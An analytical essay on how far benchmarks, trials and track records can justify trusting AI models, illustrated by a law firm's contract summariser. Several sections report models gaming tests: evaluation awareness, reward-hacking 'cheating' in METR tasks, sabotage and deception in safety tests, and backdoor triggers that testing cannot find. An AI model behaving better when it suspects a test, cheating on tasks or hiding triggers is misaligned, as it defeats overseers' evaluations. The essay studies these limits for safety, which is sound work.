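The same question matters for safety, because models do well on biology benchmarks and governments and developers worry that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested this in a laboratory trial. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants tried five tasks that together stand in for the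 process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group.

In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the group without them. Someone who had seen only the benchmark scores would probably have expected the models to help.

These percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so they are compatible with anything from a harmful effect to a large benefit. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out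 a moderate benefit, and it can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do for the same people.

Such a trial is slow, which is a serious drawback when developers replace their models every few months. A benchmark produces results within days, but it measures something different. The law firm could run a small trial of its own fairly cheaply by giving half its junior lawyers the summariser and comparing how many errors from each group reach the client.

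### Rankings and levels

Defenders of benchmarks can accept nearly all of this, because most of the faults distort the level of a score (how often the model succeeds), and many of those leave the ranking of models roughly unchanged. Moritz Hardt, who has written the fullest defence of benchmarks, makes this argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that he and Olawale Salaudeen regard stable rankings as enough to justify using a benchmark like ImageNet to track progress in engineering.

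Evidence from image recognition supports them. The ImageNet replication kept the order of the models. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite a study of 16 ImageNet models whose order carried over almost perfectly to other sets of pictures, and an experiment in which six learning methods that had raised ImageNet scores brought similar gains on a deliberately different collection. They conclude that claims about rankings are much better supported than claims about error rates. FrontierMath seems to fit the pattern. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays posts by Epoch, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

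Rankings can also be unreliable. Koyejo points out that the ImageNet result covers only one kind of change, a new and harder set of items for the same task. If some developers train specifically for a test and others don't, the ranking becomes misleading. It also means little once the best models all score near the top, and Koyejo cites a finding that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. On a test of 500 problems, a lead of two percentage points is only ten problems, a difference that luck could easily produce.

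METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, but the automated tests did not show this difference. On the same 95 issues, 61 of GPT-5's changes passed the tests, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Koyejo likens a benchmark used to guide research to a compass, and one used to declare a system ready for use to a certificate. A research benchmark only has to point developers in roughly the right direction, and a developer it misleads wastes her own training run. Wrongly certifying a system mostly harms people who had no part in the measurement. Koyejo thinks problems start when someone takes a score meant for one use and applies it to the other without new evidence. He considers regulators the hardest case. A company that doubts a benchmark can first try the product on a small scale, but a regulator often needs convincing evidence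 before anyone uses the system, and that evidence has to come from companies with a strong incentive to train for whatever test the regulator chooses.

A ranking of models can help the partner decide which one to buy, but she needs to know the model's error rate to decide whether to trust its work without checking it. Suppose one model gets 5% of contracts wrong and another gets 10% wrong. The ranking would be the same if the rates were 0.05% and 0.1%, but only at those lower rates might she reasonably act on a summary without reading the contract.

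An important exception is a firm that already relies on a junior lawyer whose error rate it finds acceptable. If the model makes fewer errors than he does on the same contracts, the firm is justified in trusting it about as much as it trusted him. Like Anthropic's comparisons between its models, this comparison relies on trust that somebody established earlier by other means. It also has to measure the properties that matter to the firm, because a model that makes fewer errors than the lawyer might make worse ones or be easier to fool.

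The firm therefore still has to count errors on its own contracts, using its own software, because error rates are what public benchmarks are worst at providing. Even that count depends on who reviews the work. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had previously accepted. If lawyers disagree as much about what makes a good summary, a second lawyer would reject many of the 1,000 summaries that the firm had counted as flawless.

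## What if the model responds to the test itself?

Even a careful count of errors on the firm's own contracts rests on the assumption that the model would have written the same summaries if nobody had planned to check them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) point out in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that capability and safety benchmarks both depend on this assumption, because behaviour in a test has to be informative about behaviour in use.

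A language model's output depends on the text it receives, and a test is a piece of text, so any feature of the wording that separates tests from ordinary work can change the answer. This difference in wording is a kind of distribution shift, but adding more items of the same kind to the test won't reduce it. Physical measurements rarely have this problem. A parcel weighs the same whether or not anyone is looking at the scale. Measuring can disturb the thing measured, as a cold thermometer slightly cools a cup of tea, but a physicist can calculate the disturbance and correct for it. People are more like models in this respect, since a junior lawyer may take more care over summaries he expects a partner to read.

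Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. Nor does awareness alone make a test misleading. Suppose a model takes a share a of test cases for tests, and mistakes a share b of real cases for tests. Let its rate of bad behaviour be p when it takes a case for a test and q when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

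rate in use − rate in the test = (a − b) × (q − p)

A test misleads only if the model can distinguish it from real use and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model classifies 90% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests. If it shows the behavior being measured on 1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 3% of the others, the test would show a rate of 1.2%, while the rate in real use would be 2.9%.

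### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to measure how well a model recognizes tests is to show it transcripts and ask whether each came from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that the leading models did much better than chance. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues repeated this with 37 open models on 500 chat transcripts. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for the human participants in Needham's study.

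Some of the models had mostly learned to recognize the format of benchmark questions. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. A model that reacts to format can still distort a test's results, but testers can fix that by copying the format of real requests.

Asking a model about a transcript doesn't reveal whether it would have recognised the test while doing the task. So developers also search its *chain of thought*, the working that many models write out before they answer, for remarks such as "This appears to be a test." Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called the model's rate of such remarks "significantly higher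 than in prior models".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated coding tasks based on employees' past work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports rates of 41.1% at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort in Apollo's tests, which gave Astra chances to deceive or sabotage.

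A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone tracking only those would have thought awareness was declining.

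Researchers hope to use a model's internal state to detect when it recognizes a test without saying so. In all six open models they examined, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7. But the pattern barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave the subject of testing out of its reasoning. They used the sign to check three families of methods for predicting from the model's internal state whether it thought it was being tested. The best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 on four sets of prompts. One reached 0.79 on real users' conversations but did no better than chance on two of the other sets.

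The sign is an imperfect label, though. It appeared on 99.7% of the exam questions in MMLU but only 2.6% of the harmful requests in a safety benchmark. The model was responding mainly to exam-like wording, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well these methods would work in safety tests.

### Acting on it

The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter this recognition. Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that this happened only in some cases, in scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave.

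*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gave wrong answers after reasoning about being evaluated. Replacing that reasoning restored correct answers in 2,402 of 2,419 samples. Such reasoning can therefore cause wrong answers, but the researchers designed the prompts to provoke it, so the result doesn't show how often this happens without such prompts.

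Other studies found little effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about testing changed open models' answers slightly or not at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

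Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 open models harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those with a warning that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those with a statement that the situation was real. If the models had behaved well only for an examiner, they should have complied more when told that the situation was real than when warned about a grader, but they complied slightly less. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may differ.

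Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse than it is. Astra attacked outside systems in the UK institute's simulations, but it often reasoned that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But during real security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated.

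The size and even the direction of the effect of recognising a test depend on the model and the behaviour, so nobody can correct test scores by a standard amount. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and its misbehaviour rate in the cases it doesn't recognise is the measured rate divided by 1 − a, where a is the fraction of test cases it recognises.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Suppose Astra recognised half its runs as tests and behaved perfectly in those. Its rate in the other 5,000 would be 0.34%, still far below Sol's. But if it silently recognised 99% of the runs as tests, all 17 cases would have come from the remaining 100, a rate of 17%. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how often Astra recognised a test without saying so, which researchers can't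 yet measure reliably. Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, given Astra's awareness of being tested and a testing period of only three days.

### Cheating for a better score

A model can also distort a test by finding a way to score well without doing the task. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task rules out. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

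| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants honest work. It may be the wrong choice for someone worried about the model's capabilities, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

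METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This is reasonable, but it means that its conclusion rested largely on evidence other than its own test.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra did misbehave much less. When OpenAI gave both models extremely hard security problems with a forbidden shortcut nearby, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did.

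Passing a test is evidence of good behaviour only if a badly behaved model would have been less likely to pass. Suppose well-behaved models pass a test 99% of the time and badly behaved ones 20% of the time. Testers who start with even odds that a model is well behaved should then raise them to about five to one after a pass. If badly behaved models recognise the test and also pass 99% of the time, the odds stay even, no matter how many times the testers repeat the test.

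There is some evidence that Astra's improvement is real. After Astra had finished training, OpenAI wrote another test, which checks whether a model respects a warning that blocks its way. Sol failed it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. Astra can't have trained on that test, and if it had only learned to pass whatever it recognised as a test, it would probably have failed less often.

### Triggers that no test can find

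In the cases so far, the difference between tested and untested behaviour has depended on cues that a tester might notice. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can hide a difference in behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

The proof uses *digital signatures*, the method that lets a computer check that a software update comes from its real publisher. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but forging one without the key is infeasible. The trainer takes an ordinary classifier and adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the input. If the classifier finds one, it gives whatever answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who found an input on which the two versions differ would have produced a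 valid signature without the key, so finding such an input is at least as hard as forging a signature.

Random testing has no realistic chance of finding the trigger. If only one input in 2¹²⁸ sets it off, a billion random tests a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

The theorem assumes that signatures are infeasible to forge, which cryptographers widely accept but have not proved. It also assumes that the tester can only feed in inputs and read outputs. Someone who can inspect the model's parameters might find the check, and the paper rules this out only for certain training methods based on random features. The theorem covers classifiers whose trainer plants the trigger on purpose, so it gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such triggers in language models.

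The theorem matters to the law firm only if the firm distrusts whoever trained the model. The rule of three still gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary contracts, because they don't contain the signature. But the theorem refutes the claim that enough testing could rule out every hidden behaviour.

In the "sleeper agents" experiments of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted simpler triggers in language models, deliberately training them to behave deceptively under certain conditions. The behaviour persisted through safety training. This showed that ordinary safety training may not remove such a behaviour once a model has it, though not that the behaviour would arise by accident.

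### Tests that resemble real work

The most direct way to deal with evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to tell from real use. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* gives a new model the conversation from a past task, up to the last turn, and has it continue from there. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.2 judged that it was being tested in 99.72% of conventional tests, 5.12% of simulated tasks and about 5.38% of real requests. Simulation therefore reduces a − b in the formula above from 94 percentage points to almost zero, so the test results can mislead very little, however the model behaves when it recognises a test.

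The simulation worked less well for Astra. OpenAI had another model compare each simulated continuation with the original and pick the real one. That model picked the simulated Astra continuation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement.

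Ordinary tasks rarely give a model the chance to do serious harm, so a tester who wants to study rare misconduct usually has to invent a situation that encourages it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a model's awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario looks. Adding convincing emails and file names may therefore do little to hide the test if nobody would really set the task.

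Testers with access to a model's internal state can instead try to suppress recognition and rerun the test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. But the suppression may be incomplete. When Donnelly and colleagues tried it on their specially trained model, the rate of the section sign fell from 14.8% to 0.9% in ordinary conversations, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. If behaviour doesn't change after suppression, the tester still has to find out whether the model stopped recognising the test.

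More simply, the law firm can run every contract through the model as usual and choose at random which summaries to check only after the model has written them. As long as nothing in the model's input reveals the choice, the summaries can't depend on it, so a equals b exactly. This also deals with the "saferous" model that is safe only when a lawyer will check its work, because nothing in its input indicates when that is. Like monitoring, though, these checks find a leak only after it has happened, and a planted trigger would stay hidden until someone used it.

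### Grounds for distrust

These doubts are mainly about good results, but OpenAI was acting on bad ones when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name in the original report. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping short. The two changes may be connected, since a model that pushes harder to finish a task has more chances to exceed its instructions. Jain described the decision in similar terms. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

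If GPT-6.1 Astra behaved better when it recognised a test, it would have behaved even worse in real use than the results suggested, and OpenAI would have had more reason to withhold it. The results could have overstated the model's misbehaviour only if it misbehaved because it took the tests for harmless simulations. Failing a test can therefore justify withholding trust from a model even when passing the same test would not justify trusting it.

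OpenAI plans to look for the cause and keep refining the model. The results of the two evaluations will guide those changes, so a new test written after the revised model has finished training would be more informative than passing the same two evaluations.

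## Can a good record justify trust when nobody can explain it?

Suppose the law firm tests its summariser on 1,000 of its own contracts, drawn at random, and keeps the model and its instructions fixed. Lawyers check every summary and find no errors. Nobody at the firm or the vendor can explain why the model does so well. Philosophers disagree about whether the partner would be justified in believing the next summary without checking it.

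### Hume's problem

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that no record of the past can prove anything about the future. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. We can't establish this assumption by logic, because a loaf could look like the others and poison us without any contradiction. We can't establish it from experience either, because its past success is a reason to rely on it only if we already accept it. Philosophers call reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones *induction*, and Hume's difficulty the *problem of induction*.

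The argument applies to junior lawyers and bridges as much as to language models, and it applies to explanations too. Someone who understood exactly how the model reads a contract would still have to assume that the mechanism will work tomorrow as it did today. Recht was right to cite Hume when he said that nobody should expect a formal proof for language models, but nobody has such a proof for bridges either. Anyone who objects to trusting language models in particular has to identify something that people have for bread and bridges but lack for language models.

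The philosopher John Norton's *material theory of induction*, which he published in 2003, suggests what that might be. Norton compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. They have the same form, but the first is good and the second is bad, because samples of one chemical element generally share a melting point while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton concludes that no general rule makes an induction good. Facts about the particular subject license it. (Facts about gemstones would likewise favour "green" over "grue".)

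When a junior lawyer handles 1,000 contracts well, the partner can trust them with the next one partly because of what the partner knows about people. People who understand a rent-review clause can usually cope with a differently worded one, and they tend to notice when a document is unlike anything they have seen. Nobody knows many facts of this kind about language models. D'Amour and colleagues found that image classifiers with almost the same scores on ordinary pictures scored differently on pixelated ones, so a model's record on familiar inputs may not show how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

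However, random sampling justifies an inference without any knowledge of the model. If the firm chose the 1,000 contracts at random, and the next contract comes from the same pool, then a high failure rate would have made the clean record very unlikely, whatever happens inside the model. How the firm drew its sample is a local fact of the sort Norton has in mind. It supports an inference about the next lease but not about the ship charter, which comes from outside the pool.

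Norton thinks his theory dissolves Hume's problem because it needs no universal assumption about the future. Critics reply that people learned each local fact through some earlier induction, which depended on further facts, and so on without end. But that regress threatens the inference about bismuth as much as the one about contracts.

### Reliable processes

In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to understand the process. For example, people had justified beliefs about what they saw long before anyone knew how eyes work.

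*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but if an unreliable machine happens to make a good cup, we have much less reason to expect another tomorrow.

On the simplest version of the theory, the partner could be justified without testing anything, as long as the model is in fact reliable. That is little help to someone who wants to find out whether it is. Durán and Formanek therefore add a requirement in their own version, *computational reliabilism*, which they developed for computer simulations that involve too many steps for anyone to check. Researchers may believe the results of a reliable simulation, but they also need reasons for calling it reliable. Durán and Formanek accept four sources of such reasons:

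- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree.
- **History.** Earlier uses of the method succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** This is a weak source on its own, because an expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

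Two kinds of evidence, checks of the program and agreement between models, are harder to obtain for a language model than for a simulation. A weather simulation can be checked against the equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody has equations for a correct contract summary, so a language model can only be compared with real cases. Agreement between models is good evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes, but language models from different companies learned from much of the same web text and may well share errors. The remaining evidence is mostly the model's track record and the opinion of experts, who base much of their opinion on that record.

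Grote and colleagues object that the last two sources assume settled standards for using the tool, and that machine learning tends to unsettle such standards. For example, people dispute how much weight a judge should give to a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. Grote and colleagues suggest that computational reliabilism may therefore assume what it is meant to provide. The law firm can partly answer this objection, since lawyers had standards for a good contract summary before language models existed. But they have had much less time to agree on when a lawyer may sign off on a summary of a contract that no person has read.

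Durán and Formanek also require each source of reliability to be reliable itself. If the firm relies on its lawyers' checks, it needs some reason to trust those checks. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends. In practice, people stop at methods they already trust, and by Hume's argument they would have to do so anyway.

Duede argues that past success is not enough. Scientists trust an instrument, on this view, because they can assess how it produces its readings, and they can't do this for an opaque model. But asking for an explanation doesn't remove the need for a track record. Grote and colleagues point out that the leading tools for explaining a model's decisions sometimes disagree with each other or are wrong. A partner who relied on such a tool would need a track record showing that its explanations are usually correct. Philosophers also disagree about whether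 demanding transparency from machines is a double standard, given that nobody can directly inspect a junior lawyer's reasoning either.

### A score of 95%

Even defenders of computational reliabilism don't think a high score is always enough to justify trust. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator": technical performance, scientific practice and the social construction of reliability. Durán's example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces.

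Wu and Zhang used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. According to Durán, their network classified about 95% of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They also considered whether lighting, camera angle or clothing could explain the result.

The random-label run is good evidence that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference was criminality. Durán judges the system unreliable despite its score. Ratti and Zuchowski report in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* that he does so because the system's categories have no connection with established evidence about crime.

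Durán rejects a high score when he sees no good reason to expect one. The reason he looks for concerns the task, not the inner workings of the network, so his test does not require an explanation of the model. Nobody has good grounds for thinking that a face contains information about a person's convictions, whereas the text of a contract contains most of what a correct summary needs. The test therefore favours the law firm, and the partner can apply it without knowing how the model works.

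### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long trusted treatments that nobody could explain. Lithium became a standard treatment for bipolar disorder around 1970, after controlled trials, and researchers still disagree about how it works. In 2019 Alex John London argued that medical knowledge is often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", much like machine learning, and that medicine deals with this by testing treatments carefully.

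Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison is useful but doesn't carry over directly. Experience has shown that drug trials work even when doctors can't explain how a drug works, but nobody can deduce from this that similar trials will work for software. Ratti and Zuchowski also draw on London's work with Jonathan Kimmelman to explain what a trial establishes. A molecule becomes a treatment only when researchers have found the dose and timing at which it helps, the patients it helps, and the outcome it improves. The further a doctor departs from those conditions, the less she can infer from the trial.

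A general chatbot satisfies few of these conditions, but the firm can satisfy most of them for its summariser.

| | Drug trial | General chatbot | The firm's summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | One molecule at a stated dose | A model the vendor may change, given any prompt | One version with fixed instructions |
| Population | Patients who meet stated criteria | Anyone, asking anything | Contracts of stated types |
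| Outcome | A stated endpoint, such as survival after five years | No single standard for a good answer | No important clause missing or wrong |

Grote and colleagues raise the population problem for large general-purpose models. They question how anyone could precisely estimate a model's performance, or even tell which data are new to it, if its training data cover most of the internet and it has no fixed range of uses.

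Narrower systems can come much closer to the medical standard. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a trial in which 80,033 women had their breast screening scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. After two years, cancer detection rates were similar in both groups, and the AI had reduced the staff's workload considerably. A hospital could rely on this result without knowing how the system reads a scan, provided it used the same system in the same way on similar patients.

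Human bodies share most of their biology, so doctors have some reason to expect a drug to work in a patient slightly older than those in the trial. This is the sort of local fact that Norton's theory requires. The firm has no comparable reason to expect its summariser to work on a type of contract slightly outside the test, and no trial design removes this difference. Using the summariser on a ship charter is like prescribing a drug for a disease that the trial didn't study, but the partner knows less about the model than a doctor knows about the body.

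### Right for the wrong reason

Some critics accept that a reliable model can justify belief but think knowledge requires more. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) considers a network that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The hospital that trained it took X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and X-rays of other patients from another. The network learned partly to tell the collections apart, for instance by the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. Vandenburgh argues that even if the network is highly accurate in use, a doctor who believes its output may have a justified, true belief but doesn't *know* that the patient has Covid.

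Philosophers make the same point with a stopped clock. Someone who looks at a clock stopped at 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14 has a true belief and good reason for it, but is right only by luck. Many philosophers say that a belief must be *safe* to count as knowledge, meaning that it could not easily have been false. The belief about the time is not safe, because the clock would still have shown 8:14 a minute later. For a model's output to be safe, it must also be true in every similar situation where the model would give it.

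A program can be highly accurate and still fail this condition completely. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 98% of the time. If 95% of the firm's leases forbid subletting, a model that always writes "the tenant may not sublet" will be right about 95% of them without reading any of them.

Vandenburgh compares such cases to a well-known puzzle about evidence. A bus has caused a crash, and one company runs 80% of the buses in the city. That company is probably responsible, but most people would not hold it liable on that evidence alone, since the evidence would be the same if another company's bus had caused the crash. A summary from the model that never reads the subletting clause is only this kind of evidence about what the clause says. A summary from a model that reads the clause is better evidence, because it would change if the clause did.

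The partner can find out which kind of model she has without looking inside it, by reversing the clause in a copy of a lease and checking whether the summary changes. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test on Covid detectors by combining healthy lungs with background features from infected patients' X-rays, and the detectors did worse on the altered images. But they used interpretability tools to choose what to alter, and a tester without such tools may not think of the alteration that matters.

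So Vandenburgh's condition doesn't require an explanation. He gives the example of a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too, computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. An analysis of its workings would show that y affects z. Yet the program is always right, because z is 0 when x is 0 and at least 1 when x is 1. Its answers are safe even though it uses something it should ignore.

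Testers still have to decide which situations count as similar. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as stability under specific changes, so a model can be robust to one change and not to another. Testers can't decide this using only a simple measure of distance between inputs. Moving a patient by a few centimetres may change most of the pixels in an X-ray without changing the diagnosis, while adding the word "not" to a lease can reverse its meaning.

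The answer also depends on where people use the model. Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe in a hospital with almost no SARS patients. Vandenburgh argues that in a hospital with many, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. By the same reasoning, a model only has to resist attacks that are likely to occur where people use it, not every conceivable attack.

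The partner may not need knowledge at all. Insurers act on probabilities every day, and a firm that can tolerate six bad summaries a year may reasonably do the same. Vandenburgh relies on the principle that people should act only on what they know. That principle is more convincing when a decision affects one person who can fairly complain that it had nothing to do with the facts of his case. A tenant has that complaint if he loses his home because most leases forbid subletting, even though his own allows it and the model is usually right.

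### Judging a chatbot by ordinary means

Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no record of 1,000 checked answers, so they have to judge the answer in front of them. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus examines five ways people usually decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that all of them work badly for chatbot answers.

- **Authority.** A chatbot produces text without any concern for whether it is true, so Magnus thinks it can't be an authority.
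- **Style.** People who write like physicists usually know some physics. A chatbot can write like a physicist about anything.
- **Content.** Readers can reject an answer that is obviously absurd, but a plausible answer may be a guess that looks like an assertion.
- **Calibration.** People test a source on what they already know and then trust it on the rest. A chatbot's knowledge may run out just where theirs does.
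- **Sampling.** Asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little. Someone who consults better sources as well hardly needs the chatbot.

In one example, ChatGPT said that a thesis named after James, Rudner and Douglas took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone could spot this error from the thesis's name alone. In another case, ChatGPT answered a question about a related topic well and then gave a plausible but false account of the thesis, which was harder to catch.

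Magnus's example comes from ChatGPT 3.5, which could not look anything up. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing fake court decisions that ChatGPT had generated, along with a false assurance to one of them that it had found the cases in legal databases. Many current chatbots can search such databases and link to the documents they cite, which lets users check a citation. However, a real document may not support the claim next to it.

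Magnus's claim that chatbots have a model of language but not of the world is more open to dispute. He discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello and found that it represented the state of the board internally. He replies that a chatbot's training mixes such games with other text of all kinds, which can cause mistakes. This is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

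Magnus's argument also doesn't show that a tested model is untrustworthy. He concedes that there may be methods beyond his five, and that his survey doesn't decisively prove that nobody can trust chatbots. Checking a random sample of the model's work is a sixth method. Unlike calibration, it doesn't assume that success on one topic carries over to another, because the sample comes from the same kind of work the firm wants done. Magnus is right that someone asking a question at home rarely has such a sample.

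### Which record counts?

Even someone with plenty of data has to decide which of it bears on her question. Magnus thinks that an overall rate of true answers makes little sense for a chatbot, because the rate varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the prompt. Suppose a model correctly answers 99% of 10,000 test questions, but only 70 of the 100 that concern rare points of law. The partner now has a question about a ship charter under foreign law, which nobody has tested the model on. The test results don't show whether the model's answer is 99% likely to be true, 70% likely, or neither.

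Statisticians call this the *reference-class problem*. The question belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate, and the rates don't determine which one to use. The problem is especially serious for reliabilism, which justifies a belief by the reliability of the process that produced it. "Asking this model a question" and "asking this model about rare points of law" both describe the process, but their success rates differ by 29 percentage points.

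The 99% figure is right for someone who knows only that the question was drawn at random from the same mix. The partner knows more than that, and using 99% would ignore the extra evidence. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. On that advice, her figure is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 79%.

Narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases. Suppose she tests the model on four other questions about ship charters, and it gets one right. Taken alone, this result is compatible with success rates from about 1% to 81%. She can compromise by starting from the 70% and adjusting it for the new results, by an amount that depends on how closely she thinks charters resemble other rare points of law.

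| Weight given to the earlier 70% | Estimated success rate on charters |
|---|---|
| As much as 1 charter question | 34% |
| As much as 10 | 57% |
| As much as 100 | 68% |

HIP-LLM, the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, similarly shares information between related tasks. But the right weight depends on facts about the model and the subject, and the four answers barely help her find that weight. Norton would say that her induction is not justified at this step.

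A vendor that defines the class after seeing the results could exclude the types of question the model failed and report a near-perfect record on the rest. The firm can prevent this by defining its classes, such as leases, loans and charters, before it scores any answers.

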